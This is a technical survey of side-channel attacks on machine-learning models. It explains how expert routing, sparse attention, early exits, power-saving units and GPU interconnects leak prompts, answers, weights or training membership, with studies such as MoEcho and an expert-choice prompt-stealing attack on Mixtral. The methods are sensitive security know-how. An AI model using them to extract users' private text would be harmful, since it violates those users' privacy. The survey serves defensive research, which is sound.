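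The researchers worked with providers on initial countermeasures. They tried random padding, grouping tokens and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. Padding also does not change the timing. For GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's service, a classifier that used only timing scored 84%, compared with 91% for one that used only packet sizes.

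## What leaks when the model chooses which parts of itself to run?

Prefix caching and speculative decoding leak text because of how a service runs its model, but some newer models also leak text because of their own design. After the embedding lookup, a dense transformer such as Llama 3.2 1B does nearly the same work for every token, so the text causes only faint differences in a trace. A model that runs only some of its parts for each token saves work, but the choice of parts depends on the text. That choice affects which memory the chip reads and how long each step takes, and an attacker can sometimes see these differences in a single trace.

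### Routing in a mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts take the place of the feed-forward step in most or all blocks. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, an open model with 16.4 billion weights, has 26 such layers with 64 experts each. A token goes to six experts per layer and uses only about 2.8 billion of the weights. (Running all 64 experts every time would hide the choice, but would also give up the saving.)

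The router calculates a score $\phi_i(u)$ for each expert $i$ from the token's current vector $u$. With $M$ experts, of which $k$ run, the rule is

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_i(u) \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest of } \phi_1(u), \dots, \phi_M(u) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only the experts with $S_i = 1$ run. The chip weights their outputs by a softmax over their scores and adds them to $u$. With 64 experts and six active, each layer has about 75 million possible sets of active experts.

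Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, first checked whether the choice of experts depends on the topic. They logged how many tokens each of the model's 1,664 experts received for prompts about different illnesses. The counts differed significantly for 353 experts between the common cold and haemophilia, but for only 85 between liver cancer and colon cancer, so prompts on similar topics use similar experts.

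An attacker can learn more about each token's experts during decode than during prefill. In prefill, the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert and runs each expert once on its whole group, so an attacker can learn only how many tokens each expert received. Suppose a layer sends each token to two of its four experts, and three tokens go to experts 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 1 and 3. The counts for experts 1 to 4 are 3, 0, 2 and 1, and they would be the same for those tokens in any order. In decode, the model processes one token at a time, so an attacker can learn exactly which experts that token used.

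### Watching the experts on a CPU and a GPU

Ding and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2 Lite on a 12-core AMD Threadripper Pro processor. The attacker's program ran on the same core as the model and shared the software library that contains the experts.

An ordinary cache attack fails here. With Flush+Reload, the attacker checks after each decode step which data the victim has brought into the cache. But an expert has 8.65 million weights, which take up at least 17 MB at 16 bits each, more than the cache can hold according to the researchers. Each expert pushes out the one before it, so at the end of the step the attacker finds only the last one.

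The researchers therefore watched main memory, which can hold all the experts. Operating systems manage memory in blocks called *pages*, and can move a page out of main memory until a program needs it again. The attacker has the system move out one page of every expert, then waits while the victim generates a token, which brings back the pages of the experts it uses. The attacker then times a read of each of these pages. A fast read means the victim used that expert. This method, called Pageout+Reload, identified 99.2% of the active experts.

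It shows whether an expert ran, but not how many tokens the expert processed. To estimate those counts in prefill, the attacker measures how long each expert runs, since a CPU runs the experts one after another and each takes time in proportion to its tokens. The attacker's program repeatedly loads its own data into the core's caches and records when loading slows down, which happens when the victim is using the same cache. The slowdowns show where one expert ends and the next begins. The estimated counts had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones.

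The attacks on a GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000, need different signals. A GPU processes an expert's tokens in parallel, and the number of threads it starts is proportional to the number of tokens. The attacker reads the thread counts from Nsight, NVIDIA's profiling tool, which didn't require administrator rights. The resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.993 with the true token counts, but the attacker gets this data from the chip's own reporting rather than by measuring a faint side effect of the computation.

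The decode attack uses the GPU's *translation lookaside buffer* (TLB), a small record of where recently used memory pages are. Each entry in the part shared by the whole GPU covers 32 MB, roughly the size of an expert in this setup. The attacker fills the TLB with their own entries, lets the victim generate a token, and then times one read in each 32 MB block. A fast read means the victim used that block.

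Each expert covers parts of two neighbouring blocks, so the attacker counts it as active only if the victim used both. This can produce false positives when several neighbours run. In one example, experts 60 and 62 together used both of expert 61's blocks, so the attacker wrongly counted 61 as active. The method identified 94.3% of the active experts.

### What the experts reveal about prompts and answers

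To turn these measurements into private information, the attacker first runs their own copy of the model on known texts and logs which experts it uses. Ding and colleagues trained one classifier to identify which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentions, using 8,000 prompts for training and 2,000 for testing. A second classifier identifies each token of the answer from the experts that token activated. Its training data came from about 3 million tokens, which took 75 hours to generate.

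| Result for DeepSeek-V2 Lite | Exact logs | Measured on the CPU | Measured on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness in a prompt identified | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Tokens of the answer recovered | 93.6% | 92.8% | 82.5% |

The first row is for short prompts based on a template the attacker already knew, so little except the patient's details changed between prompts. When the prompts were free text, the classifier found the illness in only 56.5% of short prompts and 68.8% of long ones, even with exact logs. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

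The leak was much smaller in TinyMixtral, which runs two of its four experts in each layer. That allows only six possible pairs per layer, and the classifier found the illness in 9.5% of short free-text prompts. The designs that split the work most finely therefore seem to leak the most.

An attacker can recover answers without a template, but recovery is less accurate when the classifier was trained on a different kind of text. A classifier trained only on medical answers recovered 67.8% of the tokens in a general set of answers, compared with 93.6% for one trained on the general set. Training on several subjects together mostly closed the gap. Some errors were harmless, such as "home" for "house", but one reconstruction changed the year 1999 to 1989.

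Images leak from mixture-of-experts models in the same way. Given exact logs of the expert counts in DeepSeek-VL2, which reads both images and text, a classifier picked the right person out of 300 celebrities 25% of the time.

Two studies of models that read DNA found similar leaks. In *CipherGenome* (2026), a classifier that saw only the number of tokens each expert received identified which of 16 groups of organisms the DNA came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. *GenomeOcean Anywhere* (2026) reports recovering 54% of individual tokens from routing decisions alone.

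### Rebuilding text from expert choices

Ding and colleagues' classifier processes each token separately. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, asked how much more an attacker could recover by considering neighbouring tokens together. They used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers of 32 experts each and runs four experts per layer for each token.

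One layer's choice of experts can't identify every token, because there are only 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32 and the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens. But the attacker sees 24 such choices per token. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the 24 choices together carry at most 206 bits of information, while identifying one token takes fewer than 18 bits. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the choices partly repeat each other and also depend on the rest of the text.

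They ran the model on 100 million tokens of web text, logged the chosen experts, and trained two networks to reverse the process:

- The first network sees the choices for one token and names the token. It was right 63.1% of the time.
- The second is a transformer that sees the choices for 32 tokens in a row and names all of them together. It was right 91.2% of the time, and the correct token was among its top ten guesses 94.8% of the time.

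The second network does better because the surrounding tokens help it choose between candidates that use similar experts. The test text included passwords and other strings that are hard to guess from context, but the researchers don't report separate accuracy for those.

These figures assume a perfect record of all 24 layers. To imitate measurement errors, Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the choices with random experts, which made the reconstruction less accurate but did not prevent it. They didn't test an attacker who sees only some of the layers, or texts much longer than 32 tokens.

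### How good a measured record would have to be

*MoEcho* shows that an attacker's record of expert choices can contain several errors per token and still reveal most of the text. DeepSeek-V2 Lite makes 26 × 6 = 156 expert choices per token. The record was 99.2% accurate on the CPU, or about one error per token, and 94.3% accurate on the GPU, or about nine. From the GPU record, the classifier still recovered 82.5% of the tokens, about ten percentage points fewer than on the CPU.

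A busy machine produces many more errors. When other programs ran the same model at the same time, Ding and colleagues identified fewer of the active experts. With three such programs, the share fell to 81.4% on the CPU and 68.3% on the GPU. Converted into errors per token, out of 156 choices, their results are roughly:

| Other programs running the model | Errors per token, CPU | Errors per token, GPU |
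|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| One | 14 | 23 |
| Two | 25 | 34 |
| Three | 29 | 49 |

The researchers don't report how much text an attacker could recover from a record with 49 errors per token. Nuriyev and Kulp's second network would probably recover more than a classifier that treats each token separately, because it can use neighbouring tokens to correct mistakes, but no one seems to have tried it on such a record.

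Nuriyev and Kulp also suggest that an attacker could identify the experts from a chip's power draw or radio emission, though neither study tried this. Such an attack would be harder, because the experts in a layer usually have the same shape and do the same work for each token. An attacker without access to the memory addresses would have to find some other difference between them.

### When the experts choose the tokens

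In the models above, the router chooses experts for each token separately, so one user's text has no effect on another's routing. *Expert-choice routing* reverses the selection. Each expert takes the tokens with the highest scores from the whole batch, up to a fixed number

$$K = \frac{B \times L \times \gamma}{N}$$

where $B$ is the number of texts in the batch, $L$ their length, $N$ the number of experts and $\gamma$ a capacity setting. With 32 texts of 40 tokens, eight experts and $\gamma = 1$, each expert takes 160 of the 1,280 tokens and skips the rest. This keeps the experts equally busy, but one user's tokens can push out another's.

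Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, used this to read a victim's prompt one token at a time. An attacker who already knows that the prompt begins with "pas" submits "pas" followed by a guess for the next letter, along with other texts that fill one expert's list until a single place is left. If the guess is wrong, the attacker's letter and the victim's have different scores, and the higher one gets the place. If it is right, the scores are identical, and the software gives the place to whichever text comes first in the batch. The attacker sends the batch twice, with the two texts in opposite orders. If the guess is right, swapping the order changes whether the expert processes the attacker's letter, and the attacker can detect this in the model's output.

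The researchers tested the attack on the first two layers of Mixtral, a model with eight experts per layer, after switching it to expert-choice routing. The secrets were the 1,000 most common English words, split into letters. The attack recovered 4,833 of the 4,838 letters, using about 100 queries to the victim's model per letter.

The attack requires a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and the ability to keep the victim's text in the batch for every query. In the experiment, the attacker also knew that each letter was one of 27 symbols. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of possible tokens, so Mixtral's full vocabulary of 32,000 would require more than 100,000 queries per token. The attacker also has to work out which experts processed their guess, which means testing up to $2^{16}$ = 65,536 routes on their own copy. Covering all 32 layers of Mixtral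 would raise this to $2^{256}$. Yona and colleagues called the attack "infeasible at present" against real systems, though they expected others to make it more efficient.

The attack needs no signal from the hardware, because the information arrives in the model's own output.

### A matrix unit that powers down

In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found a leak in a power-saving feature of Intel processors. Recent Intel server processors have a matrix unit called AMX in each core. When the unit is idle, the processor switches it off in stages, and the next multiplication has to wait for it to power back on. On a Xeon Gold 5420+, a multiplication took about 50 clock cycles if a program had just used the unit. As the idle period grew, this rose to about 600, 6,000, 9,000 and then 20,000 cycles (around 10 microseconds).

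An attacker running a program on the same core as the victim can time their own multiplication. If it is fast, the victim used the core's multiplication unit recently. The attacker doesn't need to read the victim's memory or see the model's output. The same delays have also been seen inside SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment.

They used this to find out which expert a model had chosen. They built a small model with two experts, of which one runs for each token. One expert had 24 layers and the other between 10 and 22. The closer the two depths were, the less often the attacker was right:

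| Difference in depth | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% |
| 6 layers | 96% |
| 5 layers | 90% |
| 4 layers | 82% |
| 3 layers | 69% |
| 2 layers | 46% |

Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so the leak has disappeared by the last row.

This model is very different from the ones people use. The researchers say it reflects an asymmetry between Mixtral's experts, but those experts are all the same size, and each is a single feed-forward step rather than a stack of 10 or 24 layers. An attacker timing AMX would probably learn nothing about which of Mixtral's experts had run, since they all use the unit for the same length of time. The 100% result matters mainly for proposed designs with experts of different sizes or a varying number of experts per token.

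### Early exits and training data

A *multi-exit* network is a more realistic target for timing attacks. It has extra output layers partway through and stops at the first one whose prediction is confident enough, so easy inputs take less time than hard ones.

Models also tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, which makes it possible to infer whether a particular text or image was in the training data (*membership inference*). *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) found that training examples tend to exit earlier than other examples, and that running time, averaged over ten runs, reveals which exit an example took.

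Kalyanapu and colleagues tried this with AMX on a 24-layer transformer that could stop after the twelfth layer. They identified 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others, for 81% accuracy overall. The attacker could tell early exits from full runs without any mistakes, so the errors presumably arise because some new examples also exit early and some training examples don't. The 81% accuracy would overstate how reliable the flags are if few candidates came from the training data. If only one in 100 did, about 95% of the flagged examples would be false positives.

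The paper's abstract also gives a figure of 99% for a convolutional network. This is how often the attacker could tell whether the network had stopped early, which is easier than inferring membership. The network had six layers and recognised handwritten digits, and the attacker was right 99.72% of the time. The researchers had made both paths take about the same total time, so timing the whole run would have told an attacker little.

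Routing choices can also reveal which examples a model was trained on. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers companies that fine-tune a public mixture-of-experts model and keep logs of its routing. The attacker sees these logs and the model's output probabilities, and practises on copies that the attacker has fine-tuned. In one test on a model fine-tuned with scientific papers, the attack identified 86.9% of the training examples without the logs and 95.3% with them, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Across nine tests, the logs added between 2.7 and 9.4 percentage points. The attacker reads the logs directly, so the study doesn't show that the attack would work with routing inferred from hardware measurements.

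A dishonest provider could also design a model to leak. *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a cloud company that supplies an image classifier but can't see its customers' images, because the classifier runs in a trusted execution environment. The company trains the model so that images with a chosen property, such as a face from a particular ethnic group, usually leave at a particular exit. It can then infer the exit from the running time, with over 99% accuracy in the paper's experiments. Over ten properties, the attack had an average F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.25 for the best alternative. The classifier's accuracy at its normal task fell by less than 1.3%, so a customer would have little reason to be suspicious.

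### Attention that skips tokens

Which earlier tokens a model attends to can also depend on the text. Some models save time by letting each token attend to only part of the text before it. If that part is a fixed window of recent tokens, the choice reveals nothing about the text. But some *sparse attention* methods pick the tokens that seem most relevant, and the chip then reads only their keys and values from the KV cache.

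*SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) showed that another program on the same GPU can detect these reads. The attack targets an application that puts the same public instructions before every user's question. The keys and values of those instructions stay in the same pages of memory, so the attacker can work out beforehand how to monitor each page. The attacker uses the GPU's cache to estimate how often the model reads each page during prefill, and the TLB to see which pages it reads for each new token during decode. A page holds the data for several tokens, so the attacker also has to estimate which of them the model used.

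The pattern of which parts run changes with the user's question and with each word of the answer. On three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, classifiers trained on these patterns identified private details in the question, such as an illness or age group, with 90.9% average accuracy. They also recovered 87.3% of the answers' tokens.

Both results depend on the fixed instructions. The answer classifier also chose from a limited list of tokens, drawn from texts the attacker had collected for the same task, so the reconstruction could never include a word outside that list. An unusual name, which may be the most private word in an answer, is therefore among the least likely to be recovered.

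## What is known about state-space, diffusion, graph, recurrent and spiking models?

Many newer models are not transformers, and some run on chips that work very differently from a GPU. Researchers have measured side channels in only some of these designs, so much of what can be said about the others is predicted from how they compute. These predictions can be wrong on a real chip, where compilers merge steps and other activity adds noise.

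| Model or chip | Prediction from the structure | Evidence discussed here |
|---|---|---|
| State-space model | Equal decode steps, however long the text | Prediction only |
| Diffusion model | One network repeated for a set number of steps | Measured: identification on a GPU |
| Graph network | Memory reads that follow the links in the input | Prediction only |
| Recurrent network | One repeat for each item in the input | Measured: identification and reconstruction on GPUs |
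| Spiking network | Time and energy that vary with the number of spikes | Measured: activity and weights on FPGAs |
| In-memory computing | A separate signal from each layer's part of the chip | Mostly simulated |
| Wafer-scale or dataflow chip | Little traffic to outside memory | Prediction only |

### State-space models

A state-space model reads a text one token at a time and folds each token into a *state*, a set of numbers whose size never changes. In the simplest form,

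$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input for token $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. In Mamba, the best-known design, some of these matrices depend on the current token, which controls how much of the old state survives.

A state-space block that keeps 16 numbers for each of 4,096 channels stores 65,536 numbers, regardless of how many tokens it has processed. The KV cache of Llama 3.2 1B grows by 1,024 numbers per block with every token, so it reaches that size after 64 tokens and holds about 10 million numbers per block after 10,000 tokens.

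The decode steps should therefore all take the same time, so an attacker could not tell from the timing of one step how much text came before it. Total running time would still reveal the lengths of the prompt and the answer, as with a transformer. The model has no attention heads, so an attacker would want to learn the size of the state instead. In a model with 16 such blocks, the state fills about 2 MB at 16 bits per number. That is easy to miss among gigabytes of weights, but an attacker who could see memory addresses might notice the chip reading and rewriting the same ones for every token.

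Other leaks should carry over unchanged from transformers. A state-space language model also looks up a row of the embedding table for each token, so the cache attack by Gao and colleagues should work on it if the lookup runs on the CPU.

Prefix caching should leak less in models that keep a recurrent state than in transformers. A server can cut a transformer's KV cache off at any token, but a saved recurrent state summarizes all the text up to one point and can't be cut back, so the server can reuse it only for a prompt that begins with all of that text. An attacker could still check whether someone had submitted a particular document, but an attacker guessing a prompt one token at a time would see no time saving until the guess reached a saved point.

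Two searches of the preprint site arXiv for side-channel attacks on state-space models found none, though a study could exist elsewhere or under other terms. The closest match was *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026), which describes an attack that works through the input text and uses no hardware signal. Certain passages overwrite the model's state, so it loses information from earlier in the text.

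The same study also tested Nemotron 3 Nano, a hybrid that combines Mamba-2 blocks with attention. In a hybrid, only the attention blocks should take longer as the text grows. An attacker could in principle work out which blocks use attention by comparing the timing of decode steps early and late in a long answer. The timing difference would be small unless the text was long.

### Diffusion models

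An image-generating diffusion model starts from random noise and runs one network repeatedly, removing some of the noise on each pass until a picture remains. A trace should show a pattern that repeats once per pass. The number of passes is usually a setting fixed in advance, so the length of the run should reveal little about what the user asked for. An attacker trying to recover the architecture could average the repeats to reduce measurement noise, as with a transformer's blocks.

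The number of repeats may not equal the number of steps. Many image generators run the network twice per step, once with the user's prompt and once without, and combine the results to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. A trace with 100 repeats could come from 50 steps with two passes each or 100 steps with one pass each.

The leakage within each repeat depends on the network. Some diffusion models use a convolutional network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it, so the equations for convolutional networks should apply. Others use a transformer, for which those equations are much less useful.

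The only measured evidence here comes from Motta's identification test on a shared GPU. The test included one pair of diffusion models, and its classifier did poorly at telling them apart.

### Graph networks

A graph network works on items and the links between them, such as people and their friendships, and updates each item's numbers by combining those of the items linked to it. One common form is

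$$h_v' = f\Big(h_v,\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} W h_u\Big)$$

where $h_v$ holds the numbers for item $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of items linked to it, and $W$ is a weight matrix.

The memory addresses should therefore reveal the graph's links, which may be the most private part of the input. If person 1 is friends with persons 3 and 7, the chip has to read rows 3 and 7 of a table to update person 1. Rows of 128 numbers would be long enough for an attacker to tell apart in the cache, as with the embedding rows of a language model. Each layer follows the same links, so the attacker would have several chances to correct a misreading. But a GPU does many reads at once, so it might be hard to work out which person each row was for.

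Timing alone would reveal much less. The amount of computation grows with the number of links, so an attacker could estimate how densely connected a group is, but not which members are linked.

Some software would avoid the leak unintentionally, because it can store a small graph as a full table, with a zero for every missing link, and multiply the whole table. It then reads the same addresses for any graph of that size. The leak could return if the hardware skips zeros. None of the studies discussed here measured a graph network.

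### Recurrent networks

Recurrent networks, which were a common choice for text and speech before transformers, apply the same step to each item of a sequence and pass a vector from one step to the next:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices and $b$ is the bias.

The number of repeats in a trace should reveal the length of the input only if the attacker knows the model's depth, because two equal layers running over 50 words repeat as often as one layer running over 100. An attacker who can choose the input could work out the depth by sending a sequence of known length.

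The first step may also be a good place to look for weights. The hidden state usually starts as zeros, so $U$ contributes nothing and an attacker using CPA could search for $W$ alone. The attacker could then calculate the first output and use the second step to search for $U$. This is an inference from the formula.

Researchers have measured how recurrent networks leak their architecture on GPUs. Motta's classifier got its best model-level score on recurrent networks, and Xiao and colleagues included them in their reconstruction tests. Mohammadi and colleagues still describe side channels in LSTMs, a widely used recurrent design, as largely unexplored.

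### Spiking networks

In a spiking network, each neuron adds up the pulses it receives and sends out a pulse, called a *spike*, only when the total crosses a threshold. Parts of the network that receive few pulses do little work, which saves energy but makes the amount of work depend on the input.

The time and energy a spiking network uses can depend strongly on its input. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey of brain-inspired hardware, describes an attack called SpikeAttack that makes small changes to an image so that the network spikes more. The altered images caused 1.7 to 2.5 times as many spikes, took 1.6 to 2.3 times as long and used 1.4 to 2.2 times as much energy. SpikeAttack is meant to waste energy, but these increases also indicate how much an observer might learn about the input by measuring time or power.

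The zero-skipping attack that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, Sparse-LeakyNets (2024), relied on a similar effect in small embedded networks.

The best measurements of spiking networks come from reconfigurable chips (FPGAs). According to *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, Goswami and colleagues recorded the power draw of a two-layer network and later of a large convolutional network trained on images of clothing. An attacker could tell from the power draw how many neurons were firing and get clues about whether connections were positive or negative. To do this, the attacker had to choose inputs that maximized the network's power draw.

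Probst, Brosch and Sigl (2025), in *Side-Channel Analysis of Integrate-and-Fire Neurons Within Spiking Neural Networks*, recovered weights and firing thresholds using *horizontal* CPA, which combines many moments from the same trace instead of relying only on many separate traces. A neuron's running total plays the same part as the running sum in an ordinary matrix multiplication, so the method carries over fairly directly.

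Evidence on analogue spiking circuits is weaker because it comes from simulation. *SCANN* (2023) simulated two layers of three neurons each. In each neuron, incoming pulses charge a small capacitor, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. Each spike left a pair of peaks in the supply current, short for an input spike and tall for a spike from a neuron. A short pair followed by two tall pairs meant that the input had made the first layer fire, which had then made the second layer fire.

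The researchers then varied four design values one at a time: the strength of the connections, the threshold, the size of the capacitor and the number of neurons per layer. Each changed the time until the second layer fired. This makes the values detectable, but not necessarily separable. To a rough approximation, the charging time is

$$t \approx \frac{C\,V_{th}}{I}$$

where $C$ is the size of the capacitor, $V_{th}$ the threshold and $I$ the incoming current. Doubling the capacitor has the same effect as halving the current, so one delay can't show which of them changed.

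Average power rose steadily with the number of neurons per layer, but not with capacitor size. It also indicated roughly what share of the connections had high resistance, but not which ones.

Sapui, Pal and Tahoori, in *FlexSpy*, simulated spiking networks on thin, bendable circuits that might be used in wearable health monitors. These circuits have little shielding, and the whole network shares one power supply. The simulated attacker adds a small resistor to the supply line and records the current. During a spike, all the active connections conduct at once, so the current rises roughly in proportion to their combined strength.

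The attack inferred the input's label from this signal with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.85 at a low supply voltage and 0.82 at a high temperature. The attack also estimated how often each layer spiked, but did not try to recover individual weights.

Sapui and colleagues simulated a recurrent network on the same kind of circuit, and it leaked less than the spiking networks. Its internal voltages changed smoothly, without the sharp edges that let the attacker line up the spiking networks' traces. The comparison used analogue circuits, so it is weak evidence about recurrent networks on a GPU, where the arithmetic happens in separate digital steps.

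### Memory that does the arithmetic

In-memory computing removes the signal that the earliest attacks on accelerators used. The chip stores weights as the conductances of memory cells in a grid, and applies the inputs as voltages along one side. The current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up along each column:

$$I_j = \sum_i V_i G_{ij}$$

The grid multiplies a vector by a matrix in one step. The weights never move, so an attacker has no weight traffic to record.

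In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) showed in simulation how an in-memory computing chip can leak a network's architecture. The weights of each layer stay in that layer's own *tiles*, which are sections of the chip. Tiles that start work at the same moment probably belong to the same layer, and the order of the start times gives the order of the layers. The time a tile takes to convert its currents into digital numbers also gives a clue to how many outputs the layer has.

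How long a tile stays active depends on the type of layer. The simulated chip feeds in 8-bit numbers one bit at a time, so a dense layer needs eight input steps. A convolutional layer that slides a 5 by 5 kernel over a 32 by 32 image, with a stride of one and no padding, has 28 × 28 = 784 positions and needs 6,272 steps. An attacker who counted those steps could divide by eight and take the square root to find the output width of 28.

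Wang and colleagues recovered the full structure of LeNet, a small image network that occupied 23 tiles. They assumed an attacker who knows the tile design, can measure each tile's power separately, and can hold back the next image until the current one has finished. Such chips normally start on the next image early, and the overlap would blur the trace. Measuring single tiles may also require opening the chip.

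A language model would be a much larger target. The simulated design uses grids of 128 by 128 cells and four columns for each column of weights. At that rate, the query matrix of one block in Llama 3.2 1B would fill 1,024 grids, and the whole model about 300,000. The attention scores are also a poor fit for this kind of memory, since both sides of the multiplication change with every input and the chip would have to keep rewriting its cells. Designers would probably leave that work to ordinary digital circuits, which could leak in the familiar ways. (These are inferences from the published design.)

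Other simulated attacks have targeted inputs and weights. *PowerGAN* (2023) used a generative network to reconstruct a user's private input from power traces. According to the survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, it recovered MRI scans even with 20% noise in the power signal. The survey also describes a simulated attack that recovered over 90% of the weights, but that attack requires a malicious circuit built into the chip.

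Some versions are digital and compute inside the same kind of memory that processors use for their caches. *Securing Weights of CIM-Based Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* reports that recent studies have found power attacks that can extract weights from these too.

Simulations leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. In phase-change memory, for example, the time needed to read a cell can depend on its stored value, which might help an attacker, but differences between cells and changes in temperature might hide the signal. Few measurements have been made on manufactured chips so far, and the survey treats the evidence for power leakage as stronger for FPGAs than for analogue memory.

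### Systolic, wafer-scale and dataflow chips

Google's TPUs use a *systolic array*, a grid of units that each multiply an input by a weight, add the product to a partial sum and pass that sum to the next unit. Registers hold the partial sums at predictable times, which suits CPA. *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators* (Nešković, Mulhem and colleagues, 2023) simulated such an array and recovered its 8-bit weights under ideal conditions.

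Plain correlation power analysis (CPA) often left several candidates for a weight, such as 23, 46 and 92. Each is double the one before, so their binary forms have the same pattern of ones, shifted by one place, and flip similar numbers of bits. The researchers also used templates recorded from known weights. On a real chip of this family, TPUXtract recovered the architecture but not the weights.

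*Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* describes MERCURY, a remote attack that recovers the architecture of a neural network running on an NVIDIA deep-learning accelerator implemented on an FPGA. The attack records small changes in voltage while the network runs, and a trained model translates the trace into a sequence of layers with an error rate below 1%.

Wafer-scale chips, single pieces of silicon many times larger than a GPU, can hold a lot of data in memory beside their computing units. If all of a model's weights fit there, an attacker watching memory outside the chip should see very little. Dataflow chips give each part of a model its own region of the chip and pass data from one region to the next. Weerasena and Mishra showed that an attacker can learn a layer's shape from this internal traffic, but their attacker needed to observe activity inside the chip.

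An attacker outside the chip would have to rely on total power or radio emission. When every region is processing a different token or image, the regions' signals overlap, and the trace might look nearly steady even though each region follows a clear pattern. A single short request on an otherwise idle chip would probably leak more, because the regions would start up one after another. None of the studies discussed here tested this on a wafer-scale chip.

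## Do these leaks reach large models in data centres?

Outsiders have measured leaks from large commercial language models, but only by timing replies, counting cached tokens or recording the sizes of encrypted packets. The attacks that use power, radio emission or a chip's memory have mostly targeted a single chip running a model with fewer than 20 billion weights. A large commercial service differs from those experiments in several ways, and most of them make an attack harder:

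| | Typical experiment | Large commercial service | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | One | Many working together | Signals overlap, but the links between chips carry new ones |
| Inputs | Known to the attacker | Mixed requests from many strangers | Faint signals from the data fade |
| Software | Known and fixed | Private and often updated | Earlier recordings stop matching |
| Attacker's position | On the same chip, or within a few metres | Outside a guarded building | Many attacks can't start |
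| Running time | Minutes to days | Continuous | Far more traces to record |

The last column is an inference from how the attacks work. Mixing many users' requests probably does the most to hide faint signals. Suppose 64 users' tokens share each decode step and contribute equally and independently to a chip's radio emission. An attacker who can predict only one user's share then needs 64 times as many traces, by the same arithmetic that favoured *Kraken*'s whole-warp prediction. If eight GPUs share the work and radiate equally, the factor rises to 512.

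The large features of a trace should survive better, because GPUs that share a model run the same operations at nearly the same time. An attacker might therefore be able to count a model's blocks even when they can't recover its weights or its users' text.

### Traffic between GPUs

A model with a trillion weights takes up about 1 TB even at 8 bits per weight, which is too much for one GPU's memory, so the software splits the model across several GPUs. One common method gives each GPU a share of every weight matrix, so each GPU has only part of the result after the attention step, and again after the feed-forward step. The GPUs exchange their parts and add them up, which creates traffic between GPUs that a model on one GPU doesn't have.

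In a model with 80 blocks and a width of 8,192, using 16-bit numbers, each token's vector takes up 16,384 bytes. Each decode step has 160 exchanges between GPUs, two per block. With 64 users in the batch, each exchange combines about 1 MB of vectors, although the traffic on any one link also depends on the number of GPUs and how the software adds the parts. An attacker who could watch a link would learn the model's depth from the number of exchanges, and the product of width and batch size from the size of each exchange. During prefill, the exchanges would also grow with the length of the prompts. In a mixture-of-experts model with its experts on different GPUs, tokens travel to their experts, so the traffic would depend on the text.

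These are predictions from the structure, and the published attacks on multi-GPU machines are much less specific. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) used an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs joined by NVLink. Data from a GPU's memory is cached on that GPU, even when another GPU reads it. An attacker with only an ordinary user account on the machine can therefore run code on one GPU, reserve memory on a neighbouring GPU, and use Prime+Probe on that neighbour's cache over NVLink.

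The attack identified which of six programs was running with 99.91% accuracy, but the programs were standard computing tasks, such as building a histogram, and little else was running on the machine. The researchers also trained a small neural network with a single hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons. The average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 for the smallest network to 10,197 for the largest, so an attacker could tell the four sizes apart. The researchers describe this as a proof of principle.

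Later studies measured the link itself. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) reported early results from congestion on NVLink. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, then tested 18 applications on a DGX-1 and on a Google Cloud machine with eight V100 GPUs. Their attacker sends small transfers over the victim's link and times them, since they take longer when the victim is using it. NVIDIA's profiling counters can also show the total traffic on a link, including other users' data, although a driver update lets operators restrict access to them. The best classifier got these F1 scores, in percent:

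| GPUs used by the victim | P100, timing only | P100, timing and counters | V100, timing only | V100, timing and counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7 | 92.2 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| 4 | 88.0 | 95.4 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| 8 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 73.4 | 85.4 |

Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. On the V100 machine, the scores fell as the victim used more GPUs, but there was no clear trend on the P100 machine. The attacker watched only one of the victim's links, and the test set had only ten traces per application.

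None of the 18 applications was a transformer. Eight simulated molecules, and ten trained small or older neural networks on images of handwritten digits. In training, each GPU held a full copy of the network and exchanged updates for all the weights after every step, so the amount of traffic roughly showed the network's size. When a service generates text, its GPUs exchange the tokens' vectors instead, so these scores are weak evidence of how well an attacker could identify a language model in use.

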